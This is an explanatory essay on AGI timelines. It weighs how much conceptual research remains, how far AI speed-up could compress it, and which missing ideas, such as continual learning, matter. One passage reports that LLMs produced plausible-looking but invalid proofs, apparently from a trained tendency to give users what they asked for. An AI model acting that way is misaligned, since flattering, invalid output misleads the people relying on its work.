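# How many decades of conceptual research AGI needs, and how far AI that is superhuman at mathematics and software could shorten them

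## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do, including work that is new to it. No such system existed in December 2026. The leading AI systems that year were large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers disagree about how far these systems are from AGI. Some think the field still lacks basic ideas about how learning and thinking work, and that such ideas take decades to find. Others expect AGI within a few years.

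People who know the arguments well can find themselves on either side. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski admits that his estimate of when superintelligence (AI better than the best human experts in every field) will arrive depends on whom he has been talking to. His median is decades away when he has talked mostly with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away when he has talked mostly with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

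The two positions can both be true if AI speeds up the research enough. "AGI needs decades of research" is a claim about the amount of work, while "AGI comes within a few years" is a claim about the calendar. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, because automating AI research "will compress so much progress into a single year". A list of missing ideas does not refute this argument, since Patel can accept the list. To refute the sceptic, someone would have to show that the abilities behind AI's achievements also shorten the search for new ideas.

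### How developers train a large language model

What AI can speed up depends a good deal on how developers make it. An LLM starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, a program gives the network text with a part missing and compares the network's prediction of that part with the real text. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of repetitions in the trillions.

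A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes outputs like the ones they preferred more likely.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a person or a program can check easily and reliably. Examples are writing a formal proof or a piece of software with tests. The model receives a problem, writes out a chain of reasoning and gives an answer. If the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. The process then repeats. Before 2023 this did not seem to work, because single steps of reasoning failed so often that models rarely reached a right answer, and training had little correct reasoning to reinforce. The method began to work well in 2024. OpenAI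 used it to build its model o1, which answered 70% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates in the field. A year earlier GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning accounted for a tiny fraction of training compute (the computing power that developers use for training) in 2024 and now accounts for most of it.

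Demski explains the gain by the limit each training method puts on a model's ability. A model trained to predict text can at best match what people write in large amounts. Human feedback raises the limit somewhat, to what people can recognise as good. On a verifiable task, a checker judges the answers, so nobody has to write or recognise a good one, and the model can surpass the people who built it.

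AI gains most in mathematics and programming because answers there are easiest to check. A proof checker or a set of software tests can check an answer without an expert. Developers can also have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep only the solutions that passed, and train the next model on those. Testing a proposal for a new kind of learning algorithm may take months of experiments, and sometimes its value is clear only once other people have built on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, draw this contrast between code, which passes or fails its test cases, and research, where somebody has to judge whether it contributes substantially to the field. They allow that the difference may require new training methods. Some skill does carry over to other fields. For example, o1 improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it for that. Developers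 can also use AI to grade work that has no exact check. How well all this works outside the verifiable fields is still open, though 80,000 Hours says it has worked "at least a bit" so far.

Training of this sort tends to produce AI that is narrowly superhuman, meaning better than the best human experts in a few fields and worse than ordinary competent people in many others. By late 2026 AI was superhuman at proving theorems, and had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It was close to superhuman in programming, where the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours, but were 80% reliable only on tasks that take an expert about three hours. GPT-6 can solve problems like the Millennium Prize one, but it "can't be my video editor", as Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

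### Conceptual research, scaling and engineering

Conceptual research means finding a new idea about how learning or thinking can work. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gives the examples of gradient descent (adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the error), search, probability distributions and universal computation. In Benson-Tilsen's view, such ideas depend heavily on a few exceptional thinkers, and many of the ideas could not have come before some earlier one. A smaller, more recent example is the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs are based. The AI newsletter TheSequence notes that almost every leading model of 2026 still contains a transformer.

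Scaling means applying a known method with more compute or more data. GPT-2, in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4, four years later, beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. The largest single cause of the improvement was applying far more compute to the same techniques. Engineering means making a known method run better or more cheaply. For example, Lambert (2026) mentions in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that companies have cut the cost of serving a model by roughly 10–30% after announcing its price.

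The borders between kinds of advance are blurred, and people classify the same advance differently. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the reasoning training of 2024 among the landmark discoveries, next to the transformer and modern deep learning. 80,000 Hours treats it as one of the new "drivers" of progress that appear every year or two, and counts the transformer and deep learning as a more fundamental kind of advance that comes about once a decade. Someone who counts ideas the way Benson-Tilsen does might find hardly any new ones in the last ten years. So a statement like "AGI needs three more ideas" means little until the speaker says how big the ideas are. "AGI needs a new paradigm" has the same problem. A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a core idea, and people use the word both for deep learning and for LLMs, which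 are one kind of deep learning.

These distinctions matter for the estimate because AI does not help equally with each kind of work. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at engineering large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Lambert expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expresses a similar view in a reply to a reader of the newsletter Import AI. Clark is very confident of further large gains in engineering, but much less sure about paradigm-shifting insights, of which AI has so far produced few. Weak conceptual ability in AI would delay AGI only a little if the remaining work is mostly scaling and engineering, as much of the path from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was, but it could determine when AGI arrives if several ideas as big as gradient descent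 are still needed.

### Remaining work and speed-up

Two quantities turn the dispute into a sum. Remaining work is the number of years of research that AGI still needs if the field keeps its present size and gets no help from AI. Speed-up is the number of years of research, at the pace without AI help, that get done in one calendar year. Then:

calendar years = remaining work ÷ speed-up

Thirty years of remaining work takes ten calendar years at a constant speed-up of 3. Finishing it in five calendar years requires an average speed-up of 6. If the speed-up changes over time, the calendar years for each period have to be calculated separately and added. For example, three calendar years at a speed-up of 2 complete six years of work, and the remaining twenty-four years of work take four calendar years at a speed-up of 6, for a total of seven.

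We measure the remaining work in years rather than person-years because doubling the number of researchers does not halve the wait if one idea has to come before the next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their forecast on two similar quantities. For each step between two levels of AI, they first estimated how long people would need without AI, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of hardware. Then they estimated a multiplier, which is 5 if a week of work with AI achieves what would take five weeks without it. Their median was 19 years of human-only research to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, but is faster and runs in many copies, to one vastly better than those researchers, and another 95 years from there to superintelligence. But their multipliers climbed from 25 to 2,000, and their median dates for the start and end of this stretch were only nine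 months apart. They say they relied heavily on intuition (the 80% interval for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million), and they have since replaced the model. Their forecast still shows that it is consistent to believe that more than a century of human-only research remains and to expect AI to finish it within a year.

Published speed-up figures do not all measure the same thing. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, used a definition in which AI progress has tripled in speed when a year's progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes four months. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with larger spending on compute, so a company could raise its figure by buying more chips, without any help from AI. The sum above should include only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this correction for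 Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which leaves a speed-up from AI of about 1.7.

If work went 1.7 times as fast, the remaining thirty years of it would take nearly eighteen. Even that estimate may be too short, because the 1.7 figure describes one company's overall progress, and the calculation should use the speed-up for whatever work is still to be done. If that work is mainly conceptual, a speed-up that came mainly from engineering does not apply to it.

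### Choosing the endpoint

How much research remains depends on what counts as AGI, and writers define it differently. Benson-Tilsen means a system that affects the world the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out, working out a great deal, and using the results to make powerful technology. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes means a system that carries out whole projects without human intervention. His test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. An 80,000 Hours article defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, but later uses the term for AI that can do most remote work.

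If developers built training material for one occupation after another until LLMs outperformed people at nearly every task, the result could meet 80,000 Hours' definition of AGI, and it might require no conceptual research. It would not meet Byrnes's definition. Byrnes points out that all people have basically the same brain design, which doesn't have to be changed when someone learns a new trade. Byrnes considers an AI that can't learn new trades this way to be the wrong kind of algorithm, and thinks the right kind still has to be discovered. Given the same facts about LLMs, the remaining conceptual work could therefore take close to zero years under the first definition and possibly decades under the second.

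Forecasts also use other endpoints. A post on Astral Codex Ten sets the bar at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers without any humans over the world's best human team without AI. This milestone comes before AGI, so a forecast for it leaves out any research that comes afterwards. One person's dates for different endpoints can also be far apart. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

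The choice of endpoint explains only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes require much the same capabilities of an AGI, and both think LLMs lack them, yet Benson-Tilsen's median is around 2075 and Byrnes guesses 5–25 years.

Anyone estimating how much research AGI needs should first define AGI, and anyone judging an estimate should check which definition it uses. A reasonable definition is AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do, including work that is new to it. "Almost all" means that the date doesn't depend on the hardest few per cent of jobs. Requiring AI to handle new work excludes systems that developers must retrain for every unfamiliar task, so the definition takes account of the sceptics' main concern.

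The next step is to name the ideas that are still missing, estimate how long people would take to find them at the pace of the past, and adjust for how much larger the field is now. The step after that is to ask what AI's record in mathematics suggests about conceptual work, which parts of AI research AI speeds up and by how much so far, and whether it could find a new paradigm. The last step is to account for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that then helps more, and combine the numbers into a range of dates.

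## Deciding which ideas are still missing

Estimating how long the missing ideas will take requires first deciding whether any are missing and how big they are. Some researchers think known methods and more compute will be enough. Others see several separate shortcomings that developers can fix one at a time, and still others think LLMs lack something deep. Benson-Tilsen and Demski discussed all these views in their 2025 debate, and Byrnes has argued at length that AGI needs a new paradigm.

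### Known methods may be enough

The simplest argument for continued progress is extrapolation. Demski pointed out that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, in every subject at once. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied, and Demski conceded, that it would be no coincidence, because the models learned from text that people wrote and so could well get stuck somewhere in the human range.

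Training on verifiable tasks avoids this objection, though it is less clear how much progress it can produce. Demski considers a suggestion, made by an attendee at an earlier live discussion, that LLMs might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. An LLM can memorise far more than any person and can chain steps of reasoning, so it could find conclusions that nobody has drawn because no single person knew all the premises. Demski would also include whatever follows by induction. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, an LLM was shown only the inputs and outputs of an unspecified Python function during training, and could sometimes write the function's code afterwards.

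A system that reached this ceiling would outdo every expert on questions that call for knowledge and reasoning, but it might not be able to produce new concepts. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model in the Treutlein experiment attached a label to elements it already had, which is the easy part of producing a new concept.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that even people who expect a new paradigm should extrapolate. In the past, a new paradigm became useful when the old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. LLMs have not reached that point, so companies have no reason to risk a replacement yet. If LLMs do reach it, companies can try existing proposals, but this works only if one of them is suitable. Benson-Tilsen compares such extrapolation to watching the number of horses on a carriage repeatedly double, from one to eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull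 a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but people had to invent several other technologies to make that happen.

Supporters of scaling often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that make good use of computing power beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a subject. Some conclude that only computing power matters. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen objects that somebody still has to find the general methods. Demski would not expect larger training runs alone to produce superintelligence by 2030, but expects companies to keep changing how they train models, as they did with human feedback in 2022 and with reasoning in 2024. So the two disagree mostly about how big the remaining changes have to be.

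### Shortcomings that developers can fix one by one

Another person at the live discussion compared the exchange to whack-a-mole: Benson-Tilsen names something LLMs cannot do, Demski suggests a way around it, and another problem appears. At some point, this person argued, one should expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet. People who worry about AI safety use the same argument against patching one danger at a time.

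Demski answers that failure does much less harm in capability research. A safety researcher who misses one problem in a superintelligent system may not get a second chance, whereas a capability researcher can try another idea whenever one fails, and doesn't need a general theory of intelligence to do so. Developers also don't have to fix every fault themselves, because once AI is good enough at AI research, it can help with those that remain.

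Unlimited retries make eventual success likely, but they don't help predict when it will come. They also work best where a failure shows up quickly. Benson-Tilsen compares AI development with evolution, which selects on an animal's whole life, so a genetic change that makes a mind slightly better over twenty years can spread just as well as one that helps within half a second. AI developers mostly train and test on short tasks with clear scores, and they try ideas on small training runs before large ones. One would expect the resulting systems to be very good at such tasks and to have gaps elsewhere. Demski agreed with all of this, but the two disagree about what happens to the gaps. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, which would leave it unable to do much creative science. Demski thinks LLMs are already slightly creative and will become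 more so with size and with training aimed at creativity.

### Something deep may be missing

Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, and that people have found few of them. Evolution found them through a very long and varied search, in which whole lives provided the feedback. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Benson-Tilsen concludes that we should spread our expectations of when AGI will arrive over a long period, unless there is strong evidence that we already have most of the ideas.

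Benson-Tilsen considers the performance of LLMs weak evidence for this, because a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do a great deal that the LLM cannot. When an AI succeeds at a task, people also tend to conclude that the system is more intelligent than they thought, and overlook the possibility that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Benson-Tilsen calls this second lesson the "missing update".

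On this view, LLMs mainly lack the ability to originate ideas. A child works out the concept of a chair largely alone and then learns the word for it, whereas an LLM takes the concept from human text. Human text contains little of the process of discovery, because people publish the finished idea and leave out the false starts and small habits of thought that led to it. Demski accepts that much of the dispute depends on this point, but thinks LLMs can pick up some of those habits anyway. Demski also suspects that people keep redefining "creativity" as whatever AI cannot do yet.

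On the pile of steel, Demski notes that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but would want a proof of concept for the core parts before predicting that the bridge will be finished within a few years. That seems a fair requirement for a confident forecast, but it isn't an argument that the ideas are missing, a claim Benson-Tilsen holds "not super strongly" in *Views on when AGI comes*.

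In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues for something more compact, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that LLMs don't have. The evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does, but the existing simulations fall far short of that.

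Byrnes takes up four objections. The most obvious is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes grants that very profitable inventions rarely come many years later than they could have, but gives examples, such as wheels on suitcases. Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about causes also looks simple in hindsight, and it came after decades of confusion. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize. That example is out of date, since a proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, although a proof is far easier to check than a new learning algorithm. A second objection is that a new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same compute. The other two objections are that LLMs will reach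 superintelligence first and that LLMs will discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects neither, but acknowledges that the piece does not argue against the first.

The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that AGI needs one. Chess programs beat the best players by searching through far more moves than a person could, and an LLM might likewise do most intellectual work in a way that no brain does. The small size of the genome suggests that the cortex's algorithm has a short description, but it could still be hard to find.

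Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about how many ideas are missing, which affects the estimate. Byrnes thinks one discovery would supply most of what is needed, and that getting from there to superintelligence would take little further research. Benson-Tilsen expects that several ideas are needed and that some can't be worked out until others have been found.

People also disagree about how far the missing ideas are from LLMs. Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and LLMs will be. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being an LLM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Benson-Tilsen warns against assuming that AGI is a smaller step away if it is a close relative of LLMs. Knowing that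 AGI will be a computer program leaves almost everything else about it open. Similarly, even if every part of an AGI used deep learning, people who understand deep learning might still not know how to build it.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen's essay *Views on when AGI comes* warns against reasoning that AGI could arrive at any time because researchers have removed certain obstacles that used to stand in the way. Even with those obstacles gone, somebody has to know how to make AGI work, just as somebody has to know how to make a bridge carry weight.

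Kokotajlo replied that things which grow often do succeed unless something stops them, and gave the example of farmers, who bred better animals for thousands of years with hardly any idea of what went on inside them. Benson-Tilsen accepts the example but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already refined, and AI developers have no such stock. If they were recombining detailed simulations of human brains, Benson-Tilsen would expect AGI considerably sooner. One could answer that human writing is also a refined stock, but that depends on how much of human thinking the writing contains.

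Another version of the "no blockers" argument is that so many people are working on AGI that someone will find whatever is needed. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is roughly true, but that it leaves open how fast they will find it. It is a mistake to use it to argue that no further understanding is necessary.

The other habit is to say "we just need X", where X is something like memory, self-play or continual learning. Once a paper presents some version of X, people cross it off the list, even though that version may have little of the power they had in mind. For example, AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, became superhuman at board games by playing against copies of itself. Self-play in a loose sense is also part of how evolution produced people, but the self-play of evolution, or of children, is far richer than a game against a copy. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show that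 its designers had most of what evolution used.

However, a weak version of X is sometimes enough. Someone who said in 2023 that LLMs just needed reinforcement learning on checkable answers to become superhuman at mathematics would have been roughly right. So to argue that X is still missing, one has to show both that the existing version is weak and that AGI needs a strong one. Most of the argument about continual learning is over whether AGI needs the strong version.

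### Learning continually

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes continual learning as updating a model's behaviour as it meets new observations, without retraining it from scratch and, ideally, without losing what it knew. Today's LLMs don't do this, because developers freeze a model's weights (its parameters) after training and then release it. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is reading notes that the software stored separately. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Developers can keep adjusting the weights after release, but training on new material tends to damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

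The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that continual learning requires no new idea, because models can keep notes. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and needs half of that space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Longer documents stay on disk, where the model can look things up. Current models are not very good at writing notes for their successors, but developers could train that skill directly by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with the notes.

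Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, says that proposals like this solve the wrong problem. They help a model keep track of information, whereas real continual learning gives it new ways of thinking that it can use to develop more. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. Byrnes imagines sealing off a data centre full of AI "geniuses" for the equivalent of a hundred years, and thinks they would come out with entire new sciences if they were like people, but not if they were LLMs.

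The argument for this rests on a thought experiment about an LLM whose training data contained no linear algebra. The LLM is given linear algebra textbooks to read, but its weights don't change. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To produce each token, an LLM passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, so understanding them takes more sequential steps than one pass allows. The model can write notes, but it reads them on the next pass with the same weights, so they are as unintelligible as the textbook. A human student can learn from the same books because her brain changes over the months she spends studying them.

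A reader objected in the comments that notes may get around the limit. A model could learn to write explanations suited to its own first layers, so that later passes could take in a new concept early and use the remaining layers to build on it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra. The reader was not convinced, and added that automating AI research might not require such deep new learning anyway, because the model has already learned the relevant mathematics. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be expensive but is one of the few proposals that could settle part of this dispute.

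Methods that do change the weights have made some progress. A commenter on the same post pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana, in which one network reads a document and produces a small weight update for an LLM, but Byrnes did not count it as real continual learning. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that weight-based methods may be closer than most people assume. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) expected continual learning to be a theme of 2027. In November 2026, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) presented work by Ying Wang, LeCun and colleagues on a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. Their model adjusts to surprises while it plans, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. This is learning after training, but it is modest compared with learning a new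 science.

### Learning from little data and forming new concepts

People learn from far less data than LLMs do. In February 2026 Byrnes said on the podcast Doom Debates that an LLM trains on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. Benson-Tilsen predicted in the debate that within the next few years no LLM would match the LLMs of the time using 1/300 of the training data, and later thought that 1/1,000 or 1/3,000 would have expressed the point better.

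Demski used to think that the gap was built into LLMs. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same data, the entrants' models reached about the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is much worse than a modern LLM. Demski replied that the entrants had tiny budgets and that a large company could probably get further. The result shows that these networks can learn language from human amounts of data, but not that they can learn everything else that way. Companies have had little reason to test this while more data was available.

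The gap hardly matters for familiar subjects, because a model that has read everything about them in advance has little left to learn. It matters for subjects that don't exist yet, where there is no data to collect and the gap is hard to distinguish from an inability to form new concepts.

According to *Views on when AGI comes*, an LLM's concepts are fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways and draw conclusions from them, but it doesn't reshape them to suit a new situation as people do, so at some point it fails to follow an analogy that a person would find easy. We can assume that a person who talks sensibly about category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) would recognise the same structures elsewhere and could modify them, but Benson-Tilsen thinks we cannot assume this of an LLM. Byrnes stresses on Doom Debates that the ability to form new concepts is quite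 ordinary. Someone who packs groceries for long enough forms one when they develop a feel for what goes where.

The evidence that LLMs lack the ability to develop new concepts comes mostly from experts' impressions. In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks, and that people doing very innovative work found that LLMs fell back on familiar ideas. Byrnes allows that an LLM might invent one such concept, but not that it could keep hold of the concept for months and build a field on it. Demski had predicted that a model that kept improving at proving theorems would eventually have to invent abstractions to do so. AI has since become superhuman at proving theorems, so its proofs are the natural place to look for such abstractions.

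### Long projects and planning

Another candidate is how to do work that lasts months and has no result anyone can check along the way. A reader of the Benson-Tilsen and Demski debate thought AI's weakness at such work was a stronger argument against early AGI than anything Benson-Tilsen had said. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had run a small vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have, and no LLM had finished a Pokémon game unless people adjusted the software around it during play. When asked what would change their mind, the reader named success at realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. The best models had passed that mark by late 2026, but software comes with tests, unlike work such as founding a company.

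Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers in September for the most likely technical reason why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that people still have many advantages over the models, and that each new model catches up in some areas but its users then find that its poor judgement or inability to check its own work holds them back. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI masters everything people can turn into a benchmark or training environment but doesn't generalise to the real world, and continual learning also remains unsolved, but considered this unlikely. Because Patel asked what might prevent superintelligence, the three answers are better evidence of which gaps insiders still see than of how serious those gaps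 are.

People sometimes also cite slow adoption as evidence that ideas are missing. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the explanation that new technology always takes a long time to spread. Patel cites Byrnes's remark that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and argues that firms would use LLMs for far more if LLMs were like such workers. That may be right, but we can't infer from it which ability is missing or whether finding it takes a new idea. Developers are already trying to extend known methods to work that is hard to check. Raschka described training in which a second LLM scores a model's explanations, and expected reinforcement learning to spread beyond mathematics and code in 2026.

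Lists of unsolved problems also often include hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones again. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting some bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. An LLM playing Pokémon used to go round in circles. Demski explained this apparent planning failure by the model's need to keep summarising its history to save space, which meant it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself. Models that finish two days' worth of programming must be managing several levels of goals somehow, so in software, at least, hierarchical planning no longer looks like a missing idea. It is still an open problem for robots, which have to plan in a changing physical world.

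### How such lists go wrong

In early 2022 LeCun argued that LLMs would never learn some things, such as the fact that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and concluded that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would not learn it from text. Within about a year LLMs answered such questions correctly. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text states. A model can also infer things from many sentences about tables, cups and pushing.

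People can also read too much into a failure that is real. In 2025 Demski reported that when asked to prove a new theorem, LLMs typically produced something plausible that contained a basic error, usually by assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer versions seemed to make the errors harder to spot rather than fix them. Anyone who took this as a basic limit was proved wrong within about a year and a half. Demski instead suggested that training had given the models a strong tendency to supply whatever the user asked for, at the expense of valid reasoning. Later events fit that explanation, since training against a proof checker doesn't reward a proof that only looks right.

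Byrnes has also retreated a little. On Doom Debates, Byrnes withdrew an earlier statement that LLMs would "plateau", because chess programs keep improving at chess without becoming more general. Byrnes also admitted to being surprised by how much LLMs could do, but still claims that they will never match a brain in some respects.

A sceptic can always respond to a failed prediction by deciding that the task didn't need real intelligence after all. Sometimes that is true, as the "missing update" implies, but Demski's complaint about the shifting meaning of creativity applies just as often. Sceptics can avoid this problem by naming the task in advance. Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to do so, because tasks that make good benchmarks tend to be short, easy to score and similar to each other, which makes them poor tests of general intelligence. But he named three things that LLMs probably wouldn't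 do in the next few years: match current LLMs with far less data, do insightful science on their own, and come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own.

### A test for calling a shortcoming conceptual

A shortcoming is conceptual if known methods would not remove it even with more compute, more data and training aimed directly at it. Nobody can observe this directly, but four questions help to judge it:

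1. Does the shortcoming persist from one generation of models to the next, on a task that someone fixed beforehand and can score reliably?
2. Have developers made a serious attempt to train it away? Byrnes notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and environments, with a great deal of the effort going into coding. A failure at something they have ignored is weak evidence.
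3. Can anyone explain why known methods must fail, in a way that predicts the result of an experiment? LeCun had an explanation, and the experiment went against it.
4. Does AGI need the ability itself, or would a substitute such as good notes do the same work?

The pushed table fails the first question, and hierarchical planning in software now does too. Demski's proofs would have passed the first question in 2025, at least by Demski's informal impression, but failed the second. Long work without checkable results is undecided because the attempts to train for it are recent. Learning from little data is a somewhat stronger candidate for a missing idea, but the BabyLM results count against the claim that known methods must fail at it, and large companies have hardly tried it.

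The strong form of continual learning, in which a system forms new concepts and keeps building on them, is the strongest candidate for a conceptual gap. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for years, and Byrnes gives a reason to expect notes to fail and proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. The case is weakest on the fourth question, because AGI has to cope with unfamiliar problems, but most of these don't require anything as new as linear algebra was in the nineteenth century.

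Accepting all five candidates doesn't mean that five ideas are missing. Learning from little data, forming concepts and learning continually could all come from one better learning algorithm, as they seem to in the brain, and that algorithm might also help with long projects. On present evidence, the number of missing ideas could be zero if notes and frequent new models are enough, one if Byrnes is right about the cortex, or several that have to come in order if Benson-Tilsen is right.

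## Estimating the wait at the human pace

The next step is to turn a rough estimate of the number and size of the missing ideas into years. Nobody can measure how long an undiscovered idea will take to find, so forecasters extrapolate from the time since the last comparable advance, multiply an assumed number of ideas by an assumed time for each, or ask people who work on AI. Their median dates for AGI range from about 2030 to about 2075, depending on the method and who uses it.

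### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In May 2026, Alexander applied it on Astral Codex Ten to the time since AI's last big advance. The transformer was then nine years old, so a new paradigm as revolutionary as LLMs should take about nine more years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance as big as deep learning should take about sixteen more years.

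The rule follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next one. Suppose the last advance came *a* years ago. The remaining wait is longer than *t* years only if the *a* years that have passed make up less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the whole gap. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, the share that has passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. So:

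probability of waiting longer than *t* years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The median wait is therefore *a* years. There is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within *a*/3 years, which is three years for an advance as big as LLMs and a little over five for one as big as deep learning. There is also a 10% chance that it takes more than 9*a* years, which is 81 years for LLMs and 144 for deep learning.

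Alexander argues that even someone who is sure AGI needs a new paradigm should give a 25% chance that researchers develop it within three to five years. That is about when people who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will come.

The estimate depends heavily on which landmark we compare the missing idea to. Alexander's list also includes the reasoning training of 2024. If the missing idea is only as big as that, *a* is 2, and there is a 25% chance of finding it within eight months. The list also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers of artificial neurons. If the missing idea is that big, the median wait is 59 years, with a 25% chance of finding it within about 20. So we can't use the law to judge whether AGI is near until we settle how big the missing idea is, which is most of what people disagree about.

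The formula also uses only the current gap between advances. If the first neural networks of the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning count as three advances of the same size, the average gap between them is a little under thirty years. If such advances arrive at a steady rate, the chance of another reaches 25% after about eight years, compared with five years under Lindy's law.

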